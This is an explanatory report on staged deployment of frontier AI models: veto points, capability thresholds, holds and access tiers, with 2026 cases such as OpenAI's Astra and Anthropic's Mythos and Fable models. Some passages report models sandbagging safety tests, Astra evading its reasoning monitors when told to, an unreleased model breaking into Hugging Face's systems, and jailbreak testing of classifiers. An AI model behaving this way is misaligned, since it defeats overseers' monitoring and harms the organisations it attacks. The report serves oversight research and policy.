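# Staged AI deployment controls and who can veto scaling decisions

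## Stages, gates and the parties who can stop a model

Staged deployment means releasing an AI model in steps, with a check before each one. A developer might give a new model first to its own staff, then to a few dozen outside testers, then to the public, and might never release the model's files. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, work this way partly because they cannot fully predict a model's abilities before training it. Some of those abilities could cause great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

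A check is useful only if someone can refuse to let the model through. Who can refuse varies by stage. It may be a person named in the company's policy or a supplier that no policy mentions.

### Terms

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or change it. Most frontier developers therefore keep the weights on guarded servers and let people use the model remotely, through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers.

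A *stage* is a step in a model's life cycle with its own permitted users, uses and safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, screening its answers with a second program (a classifier), monitoring accounts, limiting who has access, or protecting the weights from theft. A *gate* is the decision point between two stages, where the developer checks whether the model meets the conditions for moving on.

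Many of those conditions refer to a *capability threshold*, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards before it may proceed. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, included one in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model crosses it if access to the model would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with access to search engines and textbooks.

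A model can cross a capability threshold and still be released if its safeguards are ready. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body, distinguishes whether a model has the dangerous capability from whether, with its safeguards in place, it is safe enough to release or train further. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer needs a *hold*, which is a decision to keep the model or training run at its current stage, or to stop it, until it meets the conditions.

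A *scaling decision* is a decision to start, enlarge, resume or stop the training of a more capable model. Anthropic counted both better algorithms and more computing power as scaling, which seems right, since a rule about computing power alone would miss a developer that got the same gain from a better algorithm. Training needs its own gates because an unreleased model can still do damage. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a catalogue of company safety practices, notes that someone could steal or leak the model, or it could cause harm while the developer's own staff are using it.

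A *veto point* is a place in the decision where one party's refusal is enough to stop a step. A *formal veto* is a right to refuse set out in a law, contract, charter or company policy. An *effective veto* is the power to stop the step in practice, with or without a written right.

A school trip shows the difference between a formal veto and an effective one. The head teacher has a formal veto because the rules require her to sign the permission form. The coach firm has no formal say in whether the trip should go ahead, but it can stop the trip by not sending a coach if no other firm has one free. This effective veto lasts only as long as the shortage of coaches. If the head teacher learns of a problem an hour after the coach has left and can't reach the driver, she still has her formal veto but can't use it to stop the trip.

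### The parties

Inside the developer, managers run the work and usually decide first. A safety committee, in companies that have one, reviews the test results and advises whether to go on. The board of directors oversees the managers and can normally replace the chief executive. Investors supply money, sometimes in return for board seats or contractual rights over large decisions. Hosts are the cloud companies that supply computing power for a model or offer the model to their own customers. Customers are the businesses, public bodies and individuals who use the model, and a few may pay enough to matter individually. Governments can make laws, issue orders and decline to buy. Outside assessors test the model or check the developer's own tests.

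One company can fill several of these roles at once, and Microsoft is an early example. It entered a multiyear partnership with OpenAI in 2019, and in September 2020 it licensed OpenAI's language model GPT-3 for use in its own products (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft later published a safety policy for its own frontier models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares that policy with eleven other company policies. Such overlaps make vetoes harder to count. A host that owns shares in the developer loses money on them if it refuses to run the developer's new model, so it may be able to refuse but be reluctant to. A host with a competing model has a reason to refuse.

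### One model, five gates

Suppose a developer plans a model called Heron, larger than anything it has trained before.

The first gate is the start of the large training run. Managers must commit the budget, and unless the developer owns enough chips, a host must supply them. Either can stop the run by declining. The board can also stop it if the plan reaches them in time, and investors can if the developer needs their next payment to cover the bill. A government could stop the run only if it knew about it and had a law or order that covered training. Customers have no part in this decision, and most will not know that Heron is coming.

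There is little evidence at this point because Heron does not exist yet. The UK government suggests testing earlier or similar models and estimating how their dangerous abilities grow with size. In 2023, Anthropic promised to make internal forecasts before each training run, though it described them as information for executives and the board, not as hard commitments. It made a firmer promise to have security for the weights in place before training a model above the threshold. Because a model can cross a threshold partway through training, Anthropic also promised to test during the run and pause if the results warranted it.

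When training ends, the developer's engineers want to use Heron to write code or help with research on the next model. Opening the gate to internal use may take only a manager's approval and a change to some account permissions. The same managers can refuse, as can the safety committee if the company has given it that right, and the security staff who control access can at least delay it. Outsiders have little power to stop internal use. No customer or assessor has to do anything for Heron to pass, and a host that rents out the servers could in principle switch them off, but only if it knew what was running there and objected. This makes internal use the easiest of the five gates to pass without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic's 2023 policy did treat internal use as a form of deployment. For models above its threshold, the policy applied automated misuse detection to staff as well as customers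 and required the company to keep logs of internal use for at least 30 days.

At the third gate, the developer gives selected outside testers access to the model. It chooses the testers, sets the terms and opens the accounts. This is the first gate that requires the agreement of anyone besides the developer and its suppliers, because the testers must accept the terms and do the work. The UK government said good terms would include enough time, a version of the model without its safeguards, the ability to train it further, and freedom to discuss the results within limits. It also advised against letting testers download the model unless security is adequate, because each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

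Managers can prevent this step by not inviting any outside assessors. An assessor can end its own part by withdrawing, but whether that holds Heron back depends on what the developer has promised. If a law or the company's policy requires a favourable outside report before release, the assessor has a formal veto over the next gate. Otherwise, it has only its finding and perhaps permission to publish it. A damaging finding can still act as a veto in practice if customers or ministers take it seriously, but the assessor cannot count on that.

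General release depends on more parties than any other stage. Managers must approve the launch after any committee or board review the policy requires. Hosts must provide capacity for the extra traffic and, if Heron is to appear in their catalogues, list it there. Customers must want to buy it. Depending on the country, the developer may also have to notify the government or get its permission. Anyone inside the developer whose approval is required can stop the launch outright. A host can always keep Heron off its own platform, but it can keep Heron off the market only if the developer has no other way to host it. If one customer refuses, the developer usually loses only that sale.

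The developer can reverse a general release because Heron still runs on servers it controls. Reversal becomes more disruptive as customers build products on the model, so the UK government advised developers to warn customers that access might shrink and to make contingency plans. Anthropic addressed the same problem by promising that its partners would keep the models they already had during any pause in scaling. It also said its contracts must bind distribution partners to the same or similar safety measures. Without such terms, a partner could keep serving a model that the developer had put on hold.

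At the last gate, the developer releases Heron's weights for anyone to download. Managers must approve the release, an engineer must upload the files, and a website must host them. Until the upload, any insider with a right of approval can refuse, and a government with the legal power can forbid the release. Afterwards, neither has a veto, because the developer cannot recall the copies and users can train the safeguards away. Anthropic thought it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model above its threshold to pass the required safety tests with its weights released.

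Releases that withhold only part of a model have a poor record. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users who found substitute code online could run the whole system, while others could not use it at all. Still, the UK government acknowledged that for some models, the value of open weights to researchers, including safety researchers, may outweigh the risk.

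A model can also pass this gate without anyone's approval. In 2022, Stability AI planned a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering it first on hosted servers and withholding the weights until later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. Even if the managers, the board and the hosts all refuse to approve Heron's release, one careless or disloyal person with a copy can still leak the weights.

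Dividing the process into five gates is a simplification. The UK government treats giving an existing model new capabilities, such as tool use or internet access, as a separate stage, and a developer can do this at almost any point after training.

### How the practice began

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt with GPT-2, a text-generating model that it released in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, explains that the gaps allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the largest version. By then other groups had released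 larger language models, and OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. It also admitted that determined outsiders could copy such models without any release. It is therefore unclear whether holding back GPT-2 delayed the spread of its capabilities.

With GPT-3, OpenAI changed its approach, keeping the weights private and selling access through an API. At first only approved customers could buy access, and their applications had to pass a review before going live. OpenAI (2020) gave both commercial and safety reasons: sales would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model themselves, and the company could widen access slowly and cut off harmful uses. Shevlane called the general approach structured access and compared it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Users can use the model but don't get the means to rebuild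 it, and the developer can revoke their access. The standing objection is that the developer then decides who gets access, which Solaiman counts among the ways power concentrates in a few large companies. Shevlane answered that developers could let others make these decisions, or governments could regulate them.

Rules about training came later. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team became METR, proposed that developers write down in advance which model abilities would require them to stop. Anthropic was the first major company to publish such a policy, in September 2023. It committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its safety measures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Even in this first version, the company said it could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially, after consulting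 governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

Other developers followed, and in May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the UK government's words, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. The pledge covered both development and deployment, but the resulting policies often did not. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight for halting development, and six for both. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions only for halting deployment.

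## How a capability threshold triggers a hold

Most developers use a capability threshold to trigger a promised halt. The process leading to a hold has five parts: a threat model, the text of the threshold, tests, a judgement on the results, and the safeguards the model must then have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all five, so it is a convenient example.

### From threat model to hold

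A threat model describes how an AI model could cause a particular harm, including who would use it and what stops them today. OpenAI writes threat models only for severe harm, by which it means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands, or does economic damage on the scale of $100 billion or more. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up the development of better models. An area qualifies if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible on that scale without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

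OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area, High and Critical. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create new ones.

Every model the policy covers then goes through automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance what scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the results. If the model scores lower than the levels set in advance, the group may conclude that it is below the threshold. High scores alone don't establish that the model has reached the threshold, because the group also considers how sound the tests were and any other evidence. The group sends its recommendation to the company's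 leaders, who can reject it.

A model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and OpenAI must protect its weights during development. If a model reaches the Critical level, even during training, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the policy, so it would have to set the conditions for ending its own hold.

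### What the thresholds say

OpenAI's six thresholds, in paraphrase, are as follows.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat with connected equipment and no human help |
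| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws of practical use to attackers | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

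Only the self-improvement row includes a number, while the others depend on words such as "meaningful", "reasonably" and "many", which two careful people could apply differently to the same test results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, called the High cyber threshold vague and objected that a model might help human attackers enormously before it automated anything. It also said the Critical cyber threshold sounded extremely high. Less than seventeen months after publishing the text, OpenAI decided that a model had reached the Critical threshold.

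In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent and works back to scenarios that could produce them. In one scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that an expert team would need a month or more to find, and does so with much less money or time. Meta rates a model High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario. It rates a model Critical if continued development alone could do so, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting. At either level, Meta may deploy the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. It may keep developing a Critical model only if catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels".

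Meta assigns the level before it applies any safeguards, yet one of the two routes to Critical depends on whether safeguards could work. If managers believe that safeguards they haven't built yet would work, they can rate the same model High instead of Critical and keep developing it.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found that DeepMind ties these levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. In most areas DeepMind has a single level, while OpenAI and Meta have a graded series. DeepMind pairs its levels with specific degrees of security for the model weights and explains why, which OpenAI mostly does not do.

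Anthropic's 2023 threshold compared a model with search engines and textbooks. By May 2025, version 2.2 of its policy had a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. At the third level, it had to be highly unlikely that people with realistic access and resources could use the model to greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent statement for the fourth level. The 2025 wording is no longer in force, because Anthropic released a third version of the policy in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues' assessment had closed.

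OpenAI has also been rewriting its policy. It announced this on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2025 text had already promised an update before any model reached Critical. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published one. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for the safety documents it wants before each large training run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes containment during research, monitoring of internal use and protections at release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document for its legal duties in California and the European Union. The April 2025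 version therefore seems to be the latest public one, and OpenAI applied it in the case below.

### Why a developer acts before it is sure

Developers use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, which they would rather measure directly. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the options. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm itself, as when aviation regulators cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Regulators can do that because they have decades of accident records and know how aircraft fail, but nobody has such records for frontier AI. A threshold based on training compute is easy to measure but misses small models with dangerous abilities and catches large harmless ones. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, although the same capability can be harmless or disastrous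 depending on who has access to it and what safeguards surround it.

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a more general yardstick. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, measured mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own chief scientist, laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores, and the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also has no direct connection to any particular harm, so developers could use it at most to decide when to start looking for harms.

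Even a well-chosen threshold depends on the tests used to judge whether a model has reached it. A test shows only what a model did on one occasion with one set of tools, and a more skilful user may later draw out stronger performance, a problem called under-elicitation. OpenAI tries to limit this by testing a version that rarely refuses, on its strongest settings, with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model might also underperform on purpose during a safety test, which is known as sandbagging. If OpenAI cannot overcome that, its policy allows it to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability instead.

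Contamination causes the opposite error. If the questions or answers of a benchmark (a standard test set) were in the training data, a model can score well through memorization. A developer can't assume the two errors cancel out, since it rarely knows the size of either.

The usual remedy is an early-warning margin. The developer sets its warning threshold below the capability level it fears, or tests often enough that a model can't improve much between tests. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for scheduling tests both by elapsed time and by growth in computing power. Naver, a South Korean developer, promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. OpenAI's margin is to begin work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

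A "cannot rule out" standard goes further by shifting the burden of proof. The developer takes precautions until someone shows that the model isn't dangerous, rather than waiting for someone to show that it is. The case for this is mostly practical, since safeguards take weeks or months to build and confirming that a model has crossed a threshold can take weeks. A developer that waits for confirmation before building safeguards may train and use a dangerous model with weak protection in the meantime.

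### The designation of Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice dated 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. It tightened security around the model, restricted its access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. OpenAI took these steps while the finding was still provisional, and "cannot rule out" is a lower bar than the "appears likely" in its own policy.

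OpenAI made the designation final on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Either of the two conditions in the table's Critical cyber entry would have been enough: finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal. The published evidence mostly concerns the first.

The process begins with Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The score has three weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI suspected contamination. A perfect score shows only that the test was too easy to measure the model's limit. And the benchmark uses known flaws, whereas the Critical condition concerns undiscovered ones.

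To deal with the contamination, OpenAI built its own set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and produced much less text. The sample is small, so each flaw changes the success rate by five percentage points. Perhaps more significantly, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which the test had not asked it to do. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

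The expert assessments match the threshold's wording most closely. In them, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and built working attacks from them. The published results do not settle whether this amounts to "many" critical systems. The policy also requires a model to work "without human intervention", while OpenAI's announcement describes one that works without a person guiding each step, which is somewhat easier to satisfy. Still, a developer that waited for proof across dozens of systems would have waited too long, and the designation seems reasonable on this evidence.

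The announcement names no outside body that had confirmed the Critical cyber finding. In August, OpenAI had said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model, and in September it promised more results in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's first embedded assessors, outside groups working with access to its internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will study whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch them if they didn't. Their work does not include checking the Critical cyber finding.

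The missing check matters less here than it would if OpenAI had declared Astra harmless. The designation obliged the company to add safeguards and limit access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities, although it was also publicity for a very capable model. The claim in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards already reduced the risk enough for release needs outside checking more. OpenAI declared the threshold crossed and the safeguards sufficient on the same day, after the main training pauses had ended. If it had waited for a final finding before strengthening anything, it would have started on 1 September, 25 days after the first notice.

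### When a hold is worth its cost

A calculation shows how uncertain a finding can be and still justify a hold. Let *p* be the chance that the model has passed the threshold, and *L* the loss if it has and its safeguards fail. Its current safeguards fail with probability *s*₀. Extra work would lower that to *s*₁, but the delay would cause a loss of *D*.

If the developer goes ahead now, its expected loss is *p* × *s*₀ × *L*. If it holds the model and does the work, it expects to lose *p* × *s*₁ × *L* and also pays *D*. Holding is cheaper when

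*p*(*s*₀ − *s*₁)*L* > *D*.

In this illustration, the extra work cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 1%, a failure would cost $50 billion and the delay costs $200 million. If the model has passed the threshold, the work is worth 4% of $50 billion, or $2 billion. The hold is worth its cost if *p*, the probability that the model has passed the threshold, exceeds $200 million divided by $2 billion, or 10%. A developer who sees only an 11% chance that the model is dangerous (odds of eight to one against) should therefore still hold it.

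This gives "cannot rule out" a more exact meaning. Taken literally, the phrase includes even a one-in-a-million chance, and a developer that held every model that met this standard would release nothing. Developers therefore need a cut-off probability, which depends on the stakes.

The result also depends on who does the calculation. Suppose everyone accepts the same test results and puts *p* at 30%. In the table below, each party changes one of the illustrative numbers and keeps the rest.

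| Party | What it changes | Cut-off for *p* | Decision at *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | Nothing | 10% | Hold |
| Sales director | Delay costs $800 million, because customers will leave | 40% | Release |
| Sceptical engineer | Extra work only cuts the failure rate to 4% | 40% | Release |
| Government minister | Loss is $500 billion, counting damage to everyone | 1% | Hold |
| Investor | Loss is $5 billion, the part the company would pay | 100% | Release |

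All of these people have read the tests correctly. The minister and the investor differ by a factor of 100 because the minister counts harm to the public and the investor counts only the company's losses. More testing would help if they disagreed about *p*, but it can't settle whose losses to include. The engineer's objection is easier to resolve because someone can measure whether the extra work helps. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not *s*₀ and *s*₁, because a request that the model fails to refuse still has to get past other safeguards and then cause harm, but they do at least show that the difference between *s*₀ and *s*₁ can be large.

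Some of the cost continues after the hold ends. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which lasts as long as the monitoring runs. *D* should also include any benefits the public loses during the hold, such as defenders finding software flaws with the model's help. A hold also allows time for more tests, which may change *p*, but the formula leaves out that benefit. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $50 billion as equal to a certain loss of $500 million. Anyone who would prefer the certain loss to that gamble should hold at a lower *p*.

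If another developer has already released an equally dangerous model without protection, attackers may use that one, so extra safeguards on this model prevent less harm. OpenAI's competitor clause allows it to lower its safeguards in such a case if it confirms the facts, says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The logic is sound for one company at one moment, but Stelling and colleagues object that such clauses tie standards to what the rest of the industry does instead of to the amount of risk, so standards could fall across the industry.

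### How much risk developers say they accept

To apply a rule like this openly, a developer would have to publish its risk tolerance, the largest chance of a given harm that it will accept. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, looked for such statements in the safety frameworks of twelve developers. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency.

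Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The median for thresholds and tolerance was 17%. A company that copied every rival's best practice would have scored only 28% on thresholds and tolerance, compared with 75% on governance. So companies score poorly on thresholds largely because none of them has a good method for the others to copy.

Setting a risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the rest scored below 10%. Several companies described in words the outcomes they wanted to prevent. Meta's earlier framework did this best, listing catastrophic outcomes for each area. For misuse, xAI gave figures of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company stated how likely such an outcome could be before it would refuse to go ahead. In terms of the rule above, they had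 published a rough value for *L* but no values for *p* or *s*.

The scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, so a company would do well with a detailed policy it ignores and badly with a thin one, even if its private practice is careful. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The benchmark was deliberately demanding because it came from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. These limits do little to weaken the finding on tolerance, because a reader can check whether a framework contains a probability.

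The same gap appears at the end of the process, when someone has to decide whether a hold is over. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable pass mark for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often users can trick the model. OpenAI measured a 91.5% refusal rate for Astra, but its policy never set a figure that the model had to reach.

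## How access widens from testers to the public

Under a hold, a developer can still release most of a model's abilities and keep back the dangerous ones, or give the dangerous ones only to people it has vetted. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both did this with models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, though they designed the restrictions differently.

### The external stages

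The table below lists typical terms for each stage after a model leaves the developer, based mainly on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta do. Developers rarely publish the threshold a model must meet to reach the next stage, so the table lists the conditions that seem to matter in practice.

| Stage | Permitted users | Abilities switched on | Safeguards | Monitoring | Condition for moving up | How to reverse it |
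|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected testers | Invited people and organisations, often a few dozen | Nearly all, including dangerous ones | Contracts and security requirements, with few refusals | Close logging and regular contact | Test results and safeguards satisfy the developer | Close the testers' accounts |
| Trusted access | Vetted professionals and organisations | Dangerous abilities in the user's own field | Identity checks, agreed uses, secure logins, and normal limits in other fields | Review of each account's activity | Safeguards can separate harmless uses from harmful ones | Expel a user or close the programme |
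| Limited public release | A small share of ordinary customers | The public set | Refusals and classifiers | Comparison of real use with test results | No unexpected harm, and enough computing capacity | Return users to the old model |
| General release | Anyone who accepts the terms | The public set | Refusals and classifiers, stricter for suspicious accounts | Automated screening, sometimes with stored records | The model is safe without any safeguard on the developer's servers | Withdraw or restrict the model, which disrupts customers |
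| Open weights | Anyone with a copy | Everything the weights can do, once someone removes the refusals | Trained refusals and a licence | None of private use | No further stage | Impossible for existing copies |

Users may not know they are part of a limited public release. Meta calls this stage controlled deployment and gives the new model to a set percentage of a product's users, for instance to compare it with the old one. Before this stage, Meta assesses any model likely to be more capable than earlier ones in a dangerous area, and adds safeguards if the risk has risen materially. It publishes the results later, in the report that accompanies the wider release.

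Developers also skip stages or run several at once. Trusted access usually continues alongside general release, because the public version still lacks the dangerous abilities. Developers often release a restricted version of the model to a wider group first, then add individual abilities as they become more confident in their safeguards.

### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to roughly 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The partners were to search their own software for flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

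General release followed in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that a general release would need. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the safeguards robust enough. Perhaps the work was nearly finished and the earlier announcement was cautious, but without a published standard for adequate safeguards, outsiders can't tell what changed in that week.

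Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on the same day, are the same underlying model. Classifiers check whether each request to Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. If they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Glasswing partners can use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry restrictions but keep the cybersecurity ones.

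Rerouting lets Anthropic set its classifiers to be cautious with less disruption to users than refusal would cause, because a user whose harmless request triggers a classifier still gets an answer from a good model. Anthropic made the biology filter especially broad, sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of the launch, reports that Fable 5 also gives degraded answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI. That might slow dangerous self-improvement, but it would also protect Anthropic from competitors.

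Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours, the outsiders found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule out such jailbreaks completely and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. It also reported that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks with the classifiers on, but nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test.

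By September, Anthropic was letting customers use its next public model, Fable 5.1, to find software flaws, an ability it had previously kept to the restricted version. Requests to write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in, still went to Opus models instead. Mythos 5.1, the restricted version, was available through one programme for security staff and another for life scientists, and at first only to US organisations.

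### One release, different permissions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under a single name on 3 September but varied its behaviour by user. Most customers got a model with trained refusals and classifiers around it. For accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk, the model refused a wider range of cyber requests. A small group of alpha testers had access for advanced cyber work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its trusted access programme.

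OpenAI had reorganised that programme, Daybreak, in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models without the classifiers that normally screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often each combination would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several exploits.

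| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

This internal test measures willingness, so a completed request is not necessarily a successful attack. Even so, removing the classifiers made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's trained refusals remained. Daybreak Blue still helps with less extreme work, such as analysing malware or checking code. OpenAI had to train another model to unlock the rest. It has since done the same for the newer generation with GPT-6 Cyber, which goes first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, according to Johnson in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*.

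The product names are a little misleading. Anthropic sells one model as two products with different safeguards, while OpenAI presents Daybreak as a single programme even though its upper tier contains differently trained models. A developer can switch off a classifier for one customer more easily than a trained refusal, but the refusal is harder to switch off by accident.

### Blocked attacks and interrupted work

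OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share getting past the model fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.915ⁿ, which passes 50% at the eighth attempt. With Sol, it would pass 50% at the second. Real attempts aren't independent, because a request that fails once may fail every time and a jailbreak that works may keep working. The calculation still shows why developers combine refusals with monitoring, since an attacker who needs more attempts gives the developer more chances to notice and close the account.

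Monitoring has become somewhat harder in one respect. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the internal monitors when testers instructed it to avoid detection. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, so the overall effect on risk is unclear.

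The classifiers can interrupt legitimate users' work. Anthropic found that they intervened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. That figure includes requests the classifiers were right to flag, so it isn't an error rate. It also includes people who never ask about security or biology, so a malware analyst might find that most of her sessions end up with the weaker model.

In September, Anthropic promised in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that drop came from allowing customers to search for software flaws, which Anthropic had previously restricted, and part came from a more accurate classifier. These two changes affect safety differently.

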